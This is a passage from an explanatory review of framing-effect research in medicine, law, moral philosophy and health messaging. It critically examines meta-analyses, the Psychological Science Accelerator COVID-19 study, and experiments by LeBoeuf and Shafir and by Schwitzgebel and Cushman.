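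The only evidence from real decisions comes from *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, which studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on additional therapy for breast cancer. Siminoff and Fetting expected patients to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatments after hearing the outcomes framed negatively, but found no significant association between framing and treatment choice.

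This result is hard to interpret. If half of the patients had heard each frame, a study of 100 people would detect a 26-point gap about four times in five, but a ten-point gap only about one time in five. Doctors also chose their own words instead of being randomly assigned a frame, possibly to suit the patient or the treatment they favored, which could hide an effect or create a false one. Patients in a real consultation have other information, such as the doctor's recommendation, so framing probably matters less there than in a questionnaire, but this study can't show how much less.

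### Settlement offers before a judge

The evidence usually cited about judges comes from *Inside the Judicial Mind*, which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published in 2001. They gave written problems to 167 US federal magistrate judges. In one problem, a plaintiff was suing for $200,000 with a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000. Some judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 to settle, and others considered whether the defendant should pay $140,000 to settle.

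The plaintiff could settle for $60,000 or go to trial and either win $150,000 or lose $50,000. The defendant could settle and lose $140,000 or go to trial and lose either $50,000 or $250,000. For each party, settling was $10,000 better on average than going to trial. Prospect theory predicts that plaintiffs will settle more often than defendants because they are choosing between mostly good outcomes. About 40% of judges thought the plaintiff should settle, and 25% thought the defendant should.

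This 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 14, so the true effect could be tiny or as large as the usual one in the disease problem. One small experiment with a different problem is weak evidence for Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's view that judges were somewhat less susceptible to framing than other people.

Receiving $60,000 and paying $140,000 are also different events that happen to different parties, so the experiment did not compare two descriptions of the same facts. A judge who thinks defendants have better reasons to insist on a trial, such as discouraging future lawsuits, could consistently give the two parties different advice. As with the jacket and the calculator, the result is therefore weak evidence that people violate description invariance, and it does not show how judges would respond to equivalent descriptions of the same evidence.

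### Moral verdicts in 146 experiments

There is far more evidence about moral judgments by people in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 published articles, with 49,564 participants. It included only scenarios with the same expected value under the good and bad wordings, and excluded decisions people made only about themselves. When each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.57. Near the middle of the scale, this is a gap of 22 to 24 percentage points.

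McDonald and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that make the effect larger or smaller:

| Comparison | Average d | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem, all other scenarios | 0.55, 0.46 | Yes (p = .018) |
| Original disease problem, modified versions of it | 0.54, 0.53 | No |
| Human lives at risk, no lives at risk | 0.51, 0.43 | No (p = .15) |
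| Students, other people | 0.52, 0.46 | No |
| In person, online | 0.50, 0.50 | No |

Only the scenario mattered, and the scenarios varied little. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from versions with, say, a different catastrophe or number of lives, and only 36 from all other moral questions. The averages above imply a mean of roughly 0.3 for those 36. This calculation is crude because it weights each estimate equally, but it suggests that the headline figure of 0.50 overstates the effect of framing on moral judgments outside the disease problem.

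The published results also show signs of publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and many results fell close to p = .05. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this using trim-and-fill, which plots each study's effect against its precision and adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical, on the assumption that it would be if researchers had published everything. Adding 93 results lowered the average to d = 0.22, or a gap of about ten points.

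This correction is almost certainly too strong for the disease problem. Many Labs 1, which reported every result, found d = 0.60 for it. If the original disease problem has an effect of 0.60 and supplies nearly half of the estimates, the others would need to average about −0.13 to bring the overall mean down to 0.22. That is not believable, since most of them come from close variants of the same problem. Trim-and-fill overcorrects if small studies find larger effects for some other reason, such as their scenarios being ones where wording matters more.

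No large project provides a similar check on the other 36 estimates, and publication bias could account for much of their effect. An effect near 0.2 would not be surprising. The meta-analysis therefore supports a substantial effect on one moral problem that researchers had already studied thoroughly, and perhaps a small effect on the others.

### Philosophers who knew the problem

Moral philosophers seem the most likely people to resist framing, because they argue about imaginary life-and-death cases professionally and many know the disease problem. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to create the conditions in which expertise would be most likely to reduce bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

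Participants answered two problems with the same structure as the original, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each person saw one problem in the gain frame and the other in the loss frame. The table shows the share who chose the risky program in the first problem they saw.

| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
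| **Philosophers** | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| **Other academics** | 43% | 83% | 40 |

Framing affected philosophers at least as much as it affected other academics. The odds ratio was 7.9 for philosophers and 6.4 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the philosophers' odds ratio divided by the others' runs from about 0.75 to 2.1, so if philosophers are any less susceptible to framing, the difference is small.

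Both gaps are well above the 29 points in Many Labs 1, and the philosophers' gap is close to the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. It is not clear why they are so large. Participants had just answered two questions about killing one person to save five, which may have strengthened the effect of the words "die" and "saved", but nobody has tested this. A high level of education did not reduce the framing effect.

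Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took longer, a median of 77 seconds on the first problem against 45 for the others, but the framing effect was no smaller.

The researchers also asked philosophers what they knew about framing effects and loss aversion. Of the philosophers, 62% reported familiarity, 26% said they already had a stable opinion about the issue, and 13% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a detectably smaller effect.

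This last finding is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only about 65 people (13% of 497). Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that their comparisons between subgroups had an 80% chance of detecting interaction odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. Because of how they coded the variables, comparing the framing effect in two groups requires raising those figures to the fourth power. A subgroup's odds ratio would therefore have to be about three to five times smaller than that of other philosophers for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. If the gap among self-declared experts were half the usual size, the experiment might well miss the difference. The result does make it unlikely that self-declared experts show almost no framing effect.

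The result also counts against one charitable explanation of the framing effect in the disease problem, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Philosophers familiar with the problem presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so they should have shown a smaller effect if this reading were the main cause, but they did not.

Other evidence on whether expertise reduces framing effects is mixed but mostly discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 experiment by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects in the disease problem than college students. In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, researchers describe a later study in which they tested ethicists and laypeople on five biases. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman, and the question mentions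 either the people saved or the people killed. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, though they sometimes did slightly better than laypeople.

### The argument against moral intuitions

Some philosophers think these results threaten more than the reputation of their profession. Moral intuitionists hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. For example, someone who understands what torture is may be justified in believing that torturing a child for fun is wrong, even without an argument for it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine this view:

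- If intuitions form in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, they need support from an inference.
- Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
- Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know it.
- So moral intuitions in those circumstances need support from an inference.

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the second step is too hasty. Few processes are perfectly reliable, and people are justified in believing most of what they see even though they sometimes misperceive things. So it matters how often framing changes a moral judgment, which Sinnott-Armstrong had never estimated. His example of a belief too unreliable to be justified had a 45% probability of error.

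Demaree-Cotton estimated the chance that a person would have answered differently if a case had been presented another way, using the difference between the shares of people who agreed with a moral claim under the two presentations. In one experiment, Haidt and Baron (1996) described a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in the other. When the stranger version came first, 88% of participants judged lying to the friend worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. The difference is 22 points, so she gave a randomly chosen participant a 22% chance of having answered differently in the other order.

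Demaree-Cotton did this for 30 significant effects from several papers. On average, 80% of people would not have changed their judgment. She thought this was probably good enough for a belief to start out justified, though she admitted her intuitions about the threshold were weak.

### How many verdicts would have changed

However, 20% is the smallest share of judgments that could have changed. Demaree-Cotton got this figure by assuming frame monotonicity, which means that nobody moves against the general trend. Without that assumption, the subtraction used earlier for the disease problem gives a range. If p% agree under one version and q% under the other, the share who would change is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 200 − p − q.

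Applying this to her data gives the following results:

| Claim | Agreed under each version | Would change: minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a runaway trolley toward one person to save five is acceptable | 94%, 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Lying to a friend about the car is worse than lying to a stranger | 88%, 66% | 22% | 46% |
| A harmful act is worse than a harmful omission | 80%, 50% | 30% | 70% |
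| A reckless act is equally bad whether or not it causes harm | 62%, 66% | 4% | 72% |
| **Average of all 30 effects** | | **20%** | **69%** |

Between 31% and 80% of judgments would therefore have stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton treats the fourth row as showing 96% reliability, but the same percentages are possible if almost three quarters of people would have changed their answer in one direction or the other.

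The maximum is far-fetched, since it requires large groups of people to move in opposite directions, but her data include a case of opposite movement. In a dilemma about shooting one captive to save the others, 19% of non-philosophers thought the shooting was obligatory if the text said "you" and 53% if it said "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a group with equal numbers of each, 27.5% would think it obligatory in the "you" version and 31% in the "Jim" version. An experimenter who did not know who was a philosopher would see a gap of 3.5 points, even though the change of wording altered at least 30% of the answers.

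If people's answers to the two versions were statistically independent, about 46% of people would answer them differently. This is also unrealistic, because it would mean that nobody has a stable opinion about any of these cases, and many of the differences would be noise unrelated to the frame. The true average is probably closer to 20% than to 46%. Demaree-Cotton also counted only significant effects, which makes framing look stronger. Including the 12 nonsignificant comparisons in her table reduces the average minimum from 20% to about 16%.

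McDonald and colleagues make the same criticism of her method, that a difference between groups does not show how likely a frame is to determine a person's judgment. They are right, but their own average has the same limitation. They also claim to show that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, but their numbers don't support this. Their d of 0.50 is equivalent to a gap of 22 to 24 points, barely larger than her 20, and their correction reduces it to about half of hers.

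The two analyses also use almost entirely different evidence. None of Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects compares "saved" with "die". Most come from changing the order in which people read several cases, and a few come from changing "you" to a name such as "Jim". Psychologists don't usually count either as equivalence framing. She doubts that changing "you" to a name is even morally irrelevant, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

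Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which program people favor, and favoring a program is different from judging it morally right. McDonald and colleagues also excluded mere preferences, yet most of their data come from the disease problem. Much of the dispute depends on this decision. If choosing a program counts as a moral judgment, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman think it does, the best evidence about experts counts against their reliability even by Demaree-Cotton's own method. Philosophers' answers differed by 47 percentage points between frames, so at most 53% would have made the same choice in both, which is below the 55% she cites as clearly unreliable.

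### From changed answers to wrong ones

Someone who gives opposite answers to two equivalent versions of a question is still right about one of them. So if people meet the two versions equally often, a 20% chance of changing their answer produces only a 10% chance of error.

But if a moral question has one right answer, everyone who gives the other answer is wrong, whether or not the frame influenced them. For example, 80% of people agreed that a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission under one version, and 50% agreed under the other. If the claim is true, 20% were wrong under the first version and 50% under the second, an average of 35%. If it is false, the average is 65%. The lower figure is the minimum share of people who were wrong, and it does not depend on how many people the frame affected. Averaged over all 30 effects, this minimum is 34%.

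Ordinary disagreement therefore shows more error than framing does, at least for anyone who thinks these questions have right answers. Anyone who worries that an intuition might change with the order of the cases should also worry that a third of people reject it under any order. However, the cases are mostly dilemmas that philosophers designed to be difficult. Demaree-Cotton argues that people have firmer views about everyday wrongs, and that framing tends to matter less for strongly held attitudes. This seems plausible, but these experiments did not include everyday wrongs.

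She also considers the objection that judgments could be less reliable outside the laboratory, where several frames may act on them at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgment, only 51% of judgments (0.8³) would stay the same under all three. Nobody had tested how such frames combine, so the calculation shows only that 80% reliability under one frame does not guarantee 80% reliability overall.

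Counting changed verdicts also misses changes in conviction. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free* that even if framing rarely reverses an intuition, it can change its strength, and that this alone is a problem for philosophers who use intuitions as evidence. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people rated turning the trolley at 3.2 on a seven-point scale of moral badness if they read that case first, and at 4.2 if they had just read about a more disturbing way of killing one person to save five. Some may have kept the same verdict but held it with less confidence.

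In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under both versions to measure changed verdicts directly, using four types of moral framing. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments, a more modest claim than the general doubt about intuitions that Sinnott-Armstrong raised in 2008.

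## Persuasive messages worded as gains or losses

A health agency trying to persuade people to wear sunscreen can word its message as a gain, such as "If you use sunscreen, you lower your risk of skin cancer", or as a loss, such as "If you don't use sunscreen, you raise your risk of skin cancer". Both versions give the same reason to wear it.

Message framing is the framing task most like rewording an argument. The texts of the disease problem and the beef experiment contain no argument for any answer.

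### When the two messages are equivalent

The sunscreen messages are equivalent because they compare the same two risks. The first means that the risk is lower with sunscreen than without it, and the second means that the risk is higher without sunscreen than with it.

Many pairs of messages are not equivalent in this way. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) gives a British example. The gain version says that if you stay at home, you will protect the health service and people will live. The loss version says that if you do not stay at home, people will die. These have the forms "if A, then B" and "if not A, then not B", and neither follows from the other. If the hospitals could have coped even if people had not stayed at home, the first would be true and the second false. Most readers probably take each version to imply the other, so the difference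 may matter little in practice.

Two messages can also mention different outcomes. *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions* (2023) describes four kinds of message, with these examples:

| Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|
| Gain | Regular exercise will bring you good health |
| Non-loss | Daily exercise will spare you the risk of higher blood pressure |
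| Non-gain | Sitting for hours will cost you the benefits of healthy circulation |
| Loss | Sitting for long periods every day will reduce your lung capacity |

Someone who worries about their breathing could reasonably find the last message more persuasive than the second. Comparing those two would test emphasis framing, because they give different reasons to exercise. A strict equivalence pair would keep the outcome the same, for example by saying either that exercise prevents higher blood pressure or that inactivity causes it.

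Meta-analyses of these experiments usually include both strict and loose pairs. If one type of message persuaded people better on average, this would not prove that people violate description invariance, because those messages might have contained better reasons.

### The prevention and detection hypothesis

If people feel losses more strongly than gains, loss messages should always persuade better. In 1997, the psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey proposed a more specific hypothesis, based on prospect theory's claim that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

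They applied this idea to two kinds of health behavior. Prevention, such as using sunscreen, feels safe because it keeps a healthy person healthy. Detection, such as having a mammogram, feels risky because it might reveal a tumor. Gain messages should therefore work better for prevention, and loss messages for detection.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "risk". A mammogram may bring bad news, but it also makes a late diagnosis less likely. A woman who thinks about her health rather than the test result could see the mammogram as the safe option, which would reverse the prediction. Sunscreen is not a certain option either, since people who use it can still get skin cancer. So prospect theory could still be right about gambles even if the hypothesis fails.

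### What the meta-analyses found

Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen tested the hypothesis in several meta-analyses during the 2000s. Summarizing the results in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, O'Keefe and Wu (2012) report that gain and loss messages were equally persuasive for most prevention behaviors and most detection behaviors. One exception was breast cancer detection, where loss messages had a small advantage. Kühberger concludes from these and later meta-analyses that there is "considerable doubt" about whether goal framing effects exist.

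In *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) analyzed 189 effect sizes from 94 published studies, separating behavior from attitudes and intentions to look for effects that averaging these outcomes might have hidden. Gain messages encouraged prevention behavior more than loss messages did (r = 0.083), particularly skin cancer prevention, quitting smoking and physical activity. That correlation converts to a d of about 0.17, or a gap of eight percentage points near the middle of the scale. Framing had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions, or in studies that encouraged detection.

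O'Keefe and Wu compared 33 pairs of messages about preventing skin cancer, with 4,168 participants, and found an average effect of r = −0.020, very slightly in favor of loss messages. This seems to contradict Gallagher and Updegraff's result, but only three of the comparisons measured behavior. Those three averaged r = 0.044, with a 95% interval from −0.140 to 0.225, which easily includes Gallagher and Updegraff's estimate. O'Keefe and Wu's analysis therefore shows that framing barely changes what people think or intend to do about sun protection, but leaves open whether it slightly changes what they do.

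O'Keefe and Wu also searched for dissertations, but Gallagher and Updegraff used only articles from peer-reviewed journals, so publication bias could account for some of the small advantage they found.

A single experiment on gain and loss messages can mislead. In an early one, from 1999, Detweiler and colleagues gave beachgoers a sunscreen brochure worded in terms of either gains or losses, and the gain brochure was more persuasive. Later comparisons did not show a general advantage for gain messages. Because the experiment used only one brochure of each type, the gain brochure may also have been clearer or more vivid for reasons unrelated to framing. O'Keefe and Wu recommend testing several pairs of messages within one experiment, which most researchers were not doing.

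Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors*, combined 24 randomized trials about cancer, with 11,637 participants. Framing had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions. But in the six trials that recorded whether women went for breast or cervical screening, the odds of being screened were about 1.3 times as high after a loss message as after a gain message. If about half of the women would go after a gain message, this is a gap of about seven percentage points.

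The table gives the main results as values of d. Positive values favor gain messages, and negative values favor loss messages.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and Updegraff | Prevention behavior | 0.17 (about 0.06 to 0.27) |
| O'Keefe and Wu | Skin cancer prevention, all measures | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04) |
| Ainiwaer and colleagues | Prevention attitudes | 0.02 (−0.13 to 0.17) |
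| | Prevention intentions | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |
| | Detection attitudes | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.05) |
| | Detection intentions | 0.02 (−0.26 to 0.29) |
| | Breast and cervical screening | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.06) |

Both clear effects are on behavior and in the direction that Rothman and Salovey predicted, so the hypothesis may be partly true. A seven-point increase in screening would also be valuable, since rewording a letter costs almost nothing. But each effect is about a quarter of the size of the framing effect in the disease problem, and the evidence on screening covers only two cancers.

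Loss messages about breast and cervical cancer had an advantage over gain messages of 0.05 in attitudes and intentions (excluding one unusual study) and 0.15 in behavior. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, so it gives little support to Ainiwaer and colleagues' conclusion that attitudes and intentions do not reliably predict behavior.

They also mistakenly claim that the advantage of loss messages fades after six months. The odds ratio was 0.76 for screening within six months and 0.73 after that, so the estimated advantage was slightly larger later. The later result was not statistically significant because it came from only three measurements, which made it less precise.

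Many researchers now suspect that the averages hide opposite effects in different people. The 2023 paper on physical activity suggests that a frame works when it fits the reader. *Effects of message framing and risk perception on health communication*, a 2024 plan for a multicenter trial on preventing heart disease, likewise argues that neither frame has a clear advantage across behaviors and people.

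This idea is plausible, but researchers who check enough personal characteristics will find some that seem to matter by chance. O'Keefe and Wu found that loss messages had an advantage (r = −0.119) in six experiments where at most 60% of participants were women, and none in six where the share was higher. The difference was highly significant. But most of the 33 comparisons lacked exact figures on sex, and loss messages had already shown a small advantage in breast cancer studies where every participant was a woman. O'Keefe and Wu acknowledge that their result may be a fluke.

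### COVID-19 messages in 84 countries

The largest experiment avoids many of these problems. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, tested messages about COVID-19 on 15,929 people in 84 countries and 48 languages between April and September 2020. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

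Everyone read the same four recommendations: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate completely after exposure to the virus. A gain or loss message appeared above them in one of three versions, which made the result less likely to depend on one unusual phrase. In the basic version, the gain message was "If you practice these four steps, you can protect yourself and others." The loss message was "If you do not practice these four steps, you can endanger yourself and others." The messages also included the phrase "so much to gain" or "so much to lose".

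| Outcome | Loss average minus gain average | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the four steps (1 to 7) | 0.03 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1 to 7) | 0.01 | 0.004 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Support for government action against the virus (1 to 7) | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.002 to 0.06) |
| Wanting more information | −1.2 percentage points | −0.008 (−0.02 to 0.004) |
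| Anxiety (1 to 5) | 0.28 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

Only anxiety changed noticeably. The reported d for wanting information looks too small, since a drop of 1.2 percentage points from about 75% converts to roughly −0.04, but even that would be a tiny effect. The researchers repeated their analysis in hundreds of reasonable ways. In some of these analyses, an effect on intentions, policy attitudes or information seeking was statistically significant, but never large. The effect on anxiety was significant in all 162 analyses that tested it.

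Inattention does not explain the small effects. When asked at the end which message they had read, 73% of participants chose correctly from three options, and the results were similar when the researchers analyzed only those people. The effect on anxiety also shows that readers took in the difference between the messages.

Dorison and colleagues found that people who read loss messages reported more anxiety than people who read gain messages. They conclude that loss messages increase anxiety, but gain messages may have reduced it instead, since the experiment had no comparison group that read neither. The experiment also doesn't show how long the difference lasted, because participants rated their anxiety on a page that displayed part of the framed message.

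The effect on anxiety also doesn't clearly violate description invariance. "You can endanger others" suggests that the reader would be to blame for any harm, while "you can protect others" suggests that the reader would be doing good. People might reasonably feel worse after reading the first.

In *Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo, 2021), 319 people chose the messages they believed would be most effective. They judged gain messages about health to be stronger and more likely to increase people's intentions to protect themselves. However, this experiment measured beliefs about persuasion, and gain messages had no such advantage when Dorison and colleagues measured intentions directly.

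### Why messages have smaller effects than the disease problem

One reason is probably that both messages encourage the same action. In the disease problem, the gain frame pushes people toward the certain program and the loss frame pushes them toward the gamble, so the framing gap adds the two effects together. With health messages, the gap measures only how much more persuasive one version is than the other. Suppose 50% of women would go for screening without any message, 58% after a gain message and 60% after a loss message. Both messages work, but the framing gap is only two points.

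This difference follows from the design of the experiments, but none of the studies described here measured how much it matters. An experimenter could find out by turning the disease problem into an argument. One group would read that they should choose program A because it will certainly save 200 people, and the other that they should choose it because rejecting it means a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die. If the two groups made similar choices, framing would matter much less when both wordings argue for the same side.

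The two disease programs save the same number of people on average, so a small influence can change someone's choice, but the case for a recommended health behavior is usually one-sided. In the COVID-19 experiment, intentions averaged 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for either message to raise them. If 95% of people already chose an option, an odds ratio of 3.2, as in the disease problem, would raise that share only to about 98%.

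The other outcomes partly test this explanation, and it does not account for all the results. About 75% of participants wanted more information, and framing changed that share by about one point. An effect as strong as the one in the disease problem would have changed it by 15 points or more. Support for leaving decisions to individuals averaged 3.46 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale, and framing did not change it either. DeKay and colleagues also found that framing effects persisted in problems like the disease problem when one option was better on average, though perhaps not as obviously better as avoiding a serious illness.

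Wording may matter less to people who have already made up their minds. People had heard about masks and staying at home for weeks or months before they read these messages, while nobody has an opinion about program A before reading the disease problem. This explanation is plausible, but for these messages it is still a conjecture. Dorison and colleagues mention it only as a question for future research, and suggest testing messages on unfamiliar topics such as genetic testing. An experiment that compared familiar and unfamiliar recommendations would test it.

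Real stakes do not explain why framing had so little effect on intentions and attitudes, which people could report without giving up anything. People may think more carefully about their own health than about an imaginary disease. If this protected them from framing, the effects should be smaller for behavior, which takes time and effort, than for intentions. The meta-analyses found the opposite, if anything, but this evidence is only indirect because different studies measured the two outcomes.

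The disease problem makes people choose between two options, whereas most message experiments use rating scales. These scales are sensitive enough to detect framing effects, since ratings showed large effects in the allergy medicine experiments and the COVID-19 messages changed ratings of anxiety.

Delay may weaken the effect of framing on behavior. People answer the disease problem immediately, but researchers often record health behavior weeks or months after a message. For prevention behavior, Gallagher and Updegraff found an average effect of r = 0.150 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.077 when they measured it later. The difference was significant only under the assumption that all the studies in each group had the same true effect, which is unlikely for studies of such varied behaviors. Delay also cannot explain why intentions hardly changed when people reported them minutes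 after reading the message.

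## When people meet both wordings

In most framing experiments, each person sees only one wording. Outside the laboratory, people often encounter the other one too, from an opponent, a colleague or a second leaflet. This second wording, or counter-frame, could weaken the framing effect in two ways. People might notice that the two descriptions mean the same thing and settle on one answer, or the second wording might shift their answers back in the other direction. Either would shrink the average gap, but people would have stopped responding to the wording only in the first case.

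### Answering both versions

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. The students also voted twice in an imaginary election between two candidates, about 25 minutes apart. The candidates' policies were the same both times, but a different candidate represented the status quo each time. The researchers changed the names of the programs and candidates so that repeated names would not reveal that the two versions were equivalent.

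| | Disease problem | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same option both times | 72% | 62% |
| Switched in the direction of the wording | 21% | 22% |
| Switched against the wording | 7% | 16% |
| Framing gap in first answers | 32 points | 16 points |

The election is a looser test, because changing which candidate represents the status quo changes more than the description. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge this but think the change doesn't matter much.

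Some of the 72% of students who were consistent in the disease problem probably gave a first answer that depended on the wording, then repeated it. When students first answered, 25% gambled in the gain frame and 57% in the loss frame. If this 32-point gap is accurate, at least 32% of students would have gambled only in the loss frame had they answered each version without remembering the other, but only 21% did so.

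Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue for testing each person's moral judgments under both wordings. They are right that experiments that show each person only one wording cannot show how widespread framing effects are. But testing the same people twice can underestimate the effect, because people remember their earlier answers.

LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of students with high scores chose consistently across the two wordings, compared with 65% of those with low scores. In the election problem, the figures were 68% and 56%. Yet the framing gap in first answers did not differ detectably between the two groups. Students with high scores seem to have been better at recognizing the second version and matching their earlier choice, but no less influenced by the wording of the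 first.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 1998 that people with greater cognitive ability were more likely to avoid framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that this result came from people who answered both versions of the problem. It shows that more able people are more consistent, but not whether a single frame influences them less.

If consistency depends on recognizing the problem, consistency should be harder after a long delay. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that need for cognition was unrelated to consistency in *A New Look at Framing Effects* (Levin, Gaeth and colleagues, 2002), which had a one-week gap between wordings. This fits the explanation, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a difference of the size LeBoeuf and Shafir found.

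### Asking people to justify their choice

Many researchers believed that framing effects come from shallow thinking and that people would avoid them if they had to give reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this in a separate experiment with 365 students and seven problems. Each student saw one version of a problem. Half had to explain their choices briefly, and the others just chose.

| Problem | What the figures measure | One version | Other version |
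|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | Chose the gamble | Lives saved: 28% | Lives lost: 68% |
| Certain $400, or equal chances of $300 and $500 | Chose the gamble | Gains: 28% | Losses: 57% |
| Cancer treatment | Chose radiation | Survival: 27% | Mortality: 51% |
| Election | Voted for Carl | Carl is the status quo: 57% | Frank is the status quo: 39% |
| $20 theater ticket | Would buy a ticket | After losing $20 in cash: 83% | After losing a $20 ticket: 63% |
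| Fall in real wages | Fairness, on a 4-point scale | Nominal raise: 2.79 | Nominal cut: 2.35 |
| Tax allowance for children | Favored the poor (−1 to 1) | Benefit: 0.45 | Surcharge: −0.90 |

All seven problems produced a clear framing effect, and giving reasons did not reliably reduce it in any of them. The only significant difference was in the cancer problem, where the effect was larger among students who justified their choice. Framing had a significant effect on them but not on the others. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe this as one significant result out of 28, but seven of those tests did not involve the frame. One significant result in the remaining 21 is about what chance would produce.

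The evidence is weaker for any single problem. For the disease problem, each combination of frame and instruction had about 58 students. If giving reasons had reduced the gap from 50 points to 30, an experiment of this size would have detected the difference only about four times in ten. The evidence against a large benefit is that giving reasons did not consistently reduce the gap across seven problems. The instruction was also mild, since it asked only for a brief rationale.

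Earlier experiments had given mixed results, which LeBoeuf and Shafir review:

- Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley found in 1991 that framing affected choices only when people did not have to give a rationale. But several of their problems showed no framing effect in either condition, so they were poor tests of whether reasons remove it.
- Kazuhisa Takemura found no framing effect among people who justified their choices in a 1994 experiment, but his 1993 experiment points the other way. With justification, 54% gambled in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people gambled under both wordings. By the measure used for Many Labs 1, it is a gap of 27 points, about the usual size.
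- Winston Sieck and Frank Yates reported a smaller effect in 1997, but only when people had to contemplate the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, a gap of 18 points remained in the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that the long wait may have worked by distracting people from the original wording.
- In two other experiments, everyone had to justify their choice and framing effects appeared anyway. Without a comparison group, these experiments cannot show whether the effects were smaller than usual.

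Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that prompting philosophers to reflect did not reduce framing effects, which agrees with the more pessimistic results. Asking for reasons may help a little in some settings, but nobody has shown that it reliably removes the effect. Several researchers were nevertheless citing the benefit as established by 2003.

One explanation is that people who see only one wording look for reasons in that wording. Someone who reads that program A saves 200 people can write a sensible paragraph about the value of saving them for certain. More effort may improve the argument without bringing the other description to mind.

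### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory gives a more exact account of how wording could shape people's reasons, in which considering one side first makes reasons for the other harder to think of. In the disease problem, a certain gain is attractive, so people start with reasons to take it, but a certain loss is unpleasant, so they turn sooner to reasons for gambling.

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this on Mechanical Turk with a version of the problem concerning 720 people. Before choosing, participants typed their thoughts one at a time, about four on average. After choosing, they marked each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programs. The researchers counted an advantage of the certain program or a disadvantage of the gamble as a reason for certainty,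 and the reverse as a reason for gambling.

They then measured the order with this score:

order = 2 × (median position of reasons for gambling − median position of reasons for certainty) / number of reasons

If someone lists two reasons for the certain option and then two for gambling, the median positions of the two sets are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is +1. The opposite order gives −1. If the reasons alternate, starting with one for the certain option, the median positions are 2 and 3 and the score is +0.5.

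Among the 170 people who passed an attention check, the score averaged 0.40 in the gain frame and 0.14 in the loss frame (p = .052). On average, participants listed 1.18 more reasons for certainty than for gambling in the gain frame, but only 0.41 more in the loss frame (p = .013). The certain program was chosen by 71% in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame.

In a statistical model, about 10 points of this 16-point gap were associated with the order and number of reasons, and the other 6 were not. Those 6 points were not statistically significant, but their margin of error was about 12 points, so the experiment cannot show that reasons explain the whole effect. Participants also classified their thoughts after choosing, so someone who had chosen the gamble may have been inclined to read an ambiguous thought as a reason for it. This would make reasons look more influential than they were.

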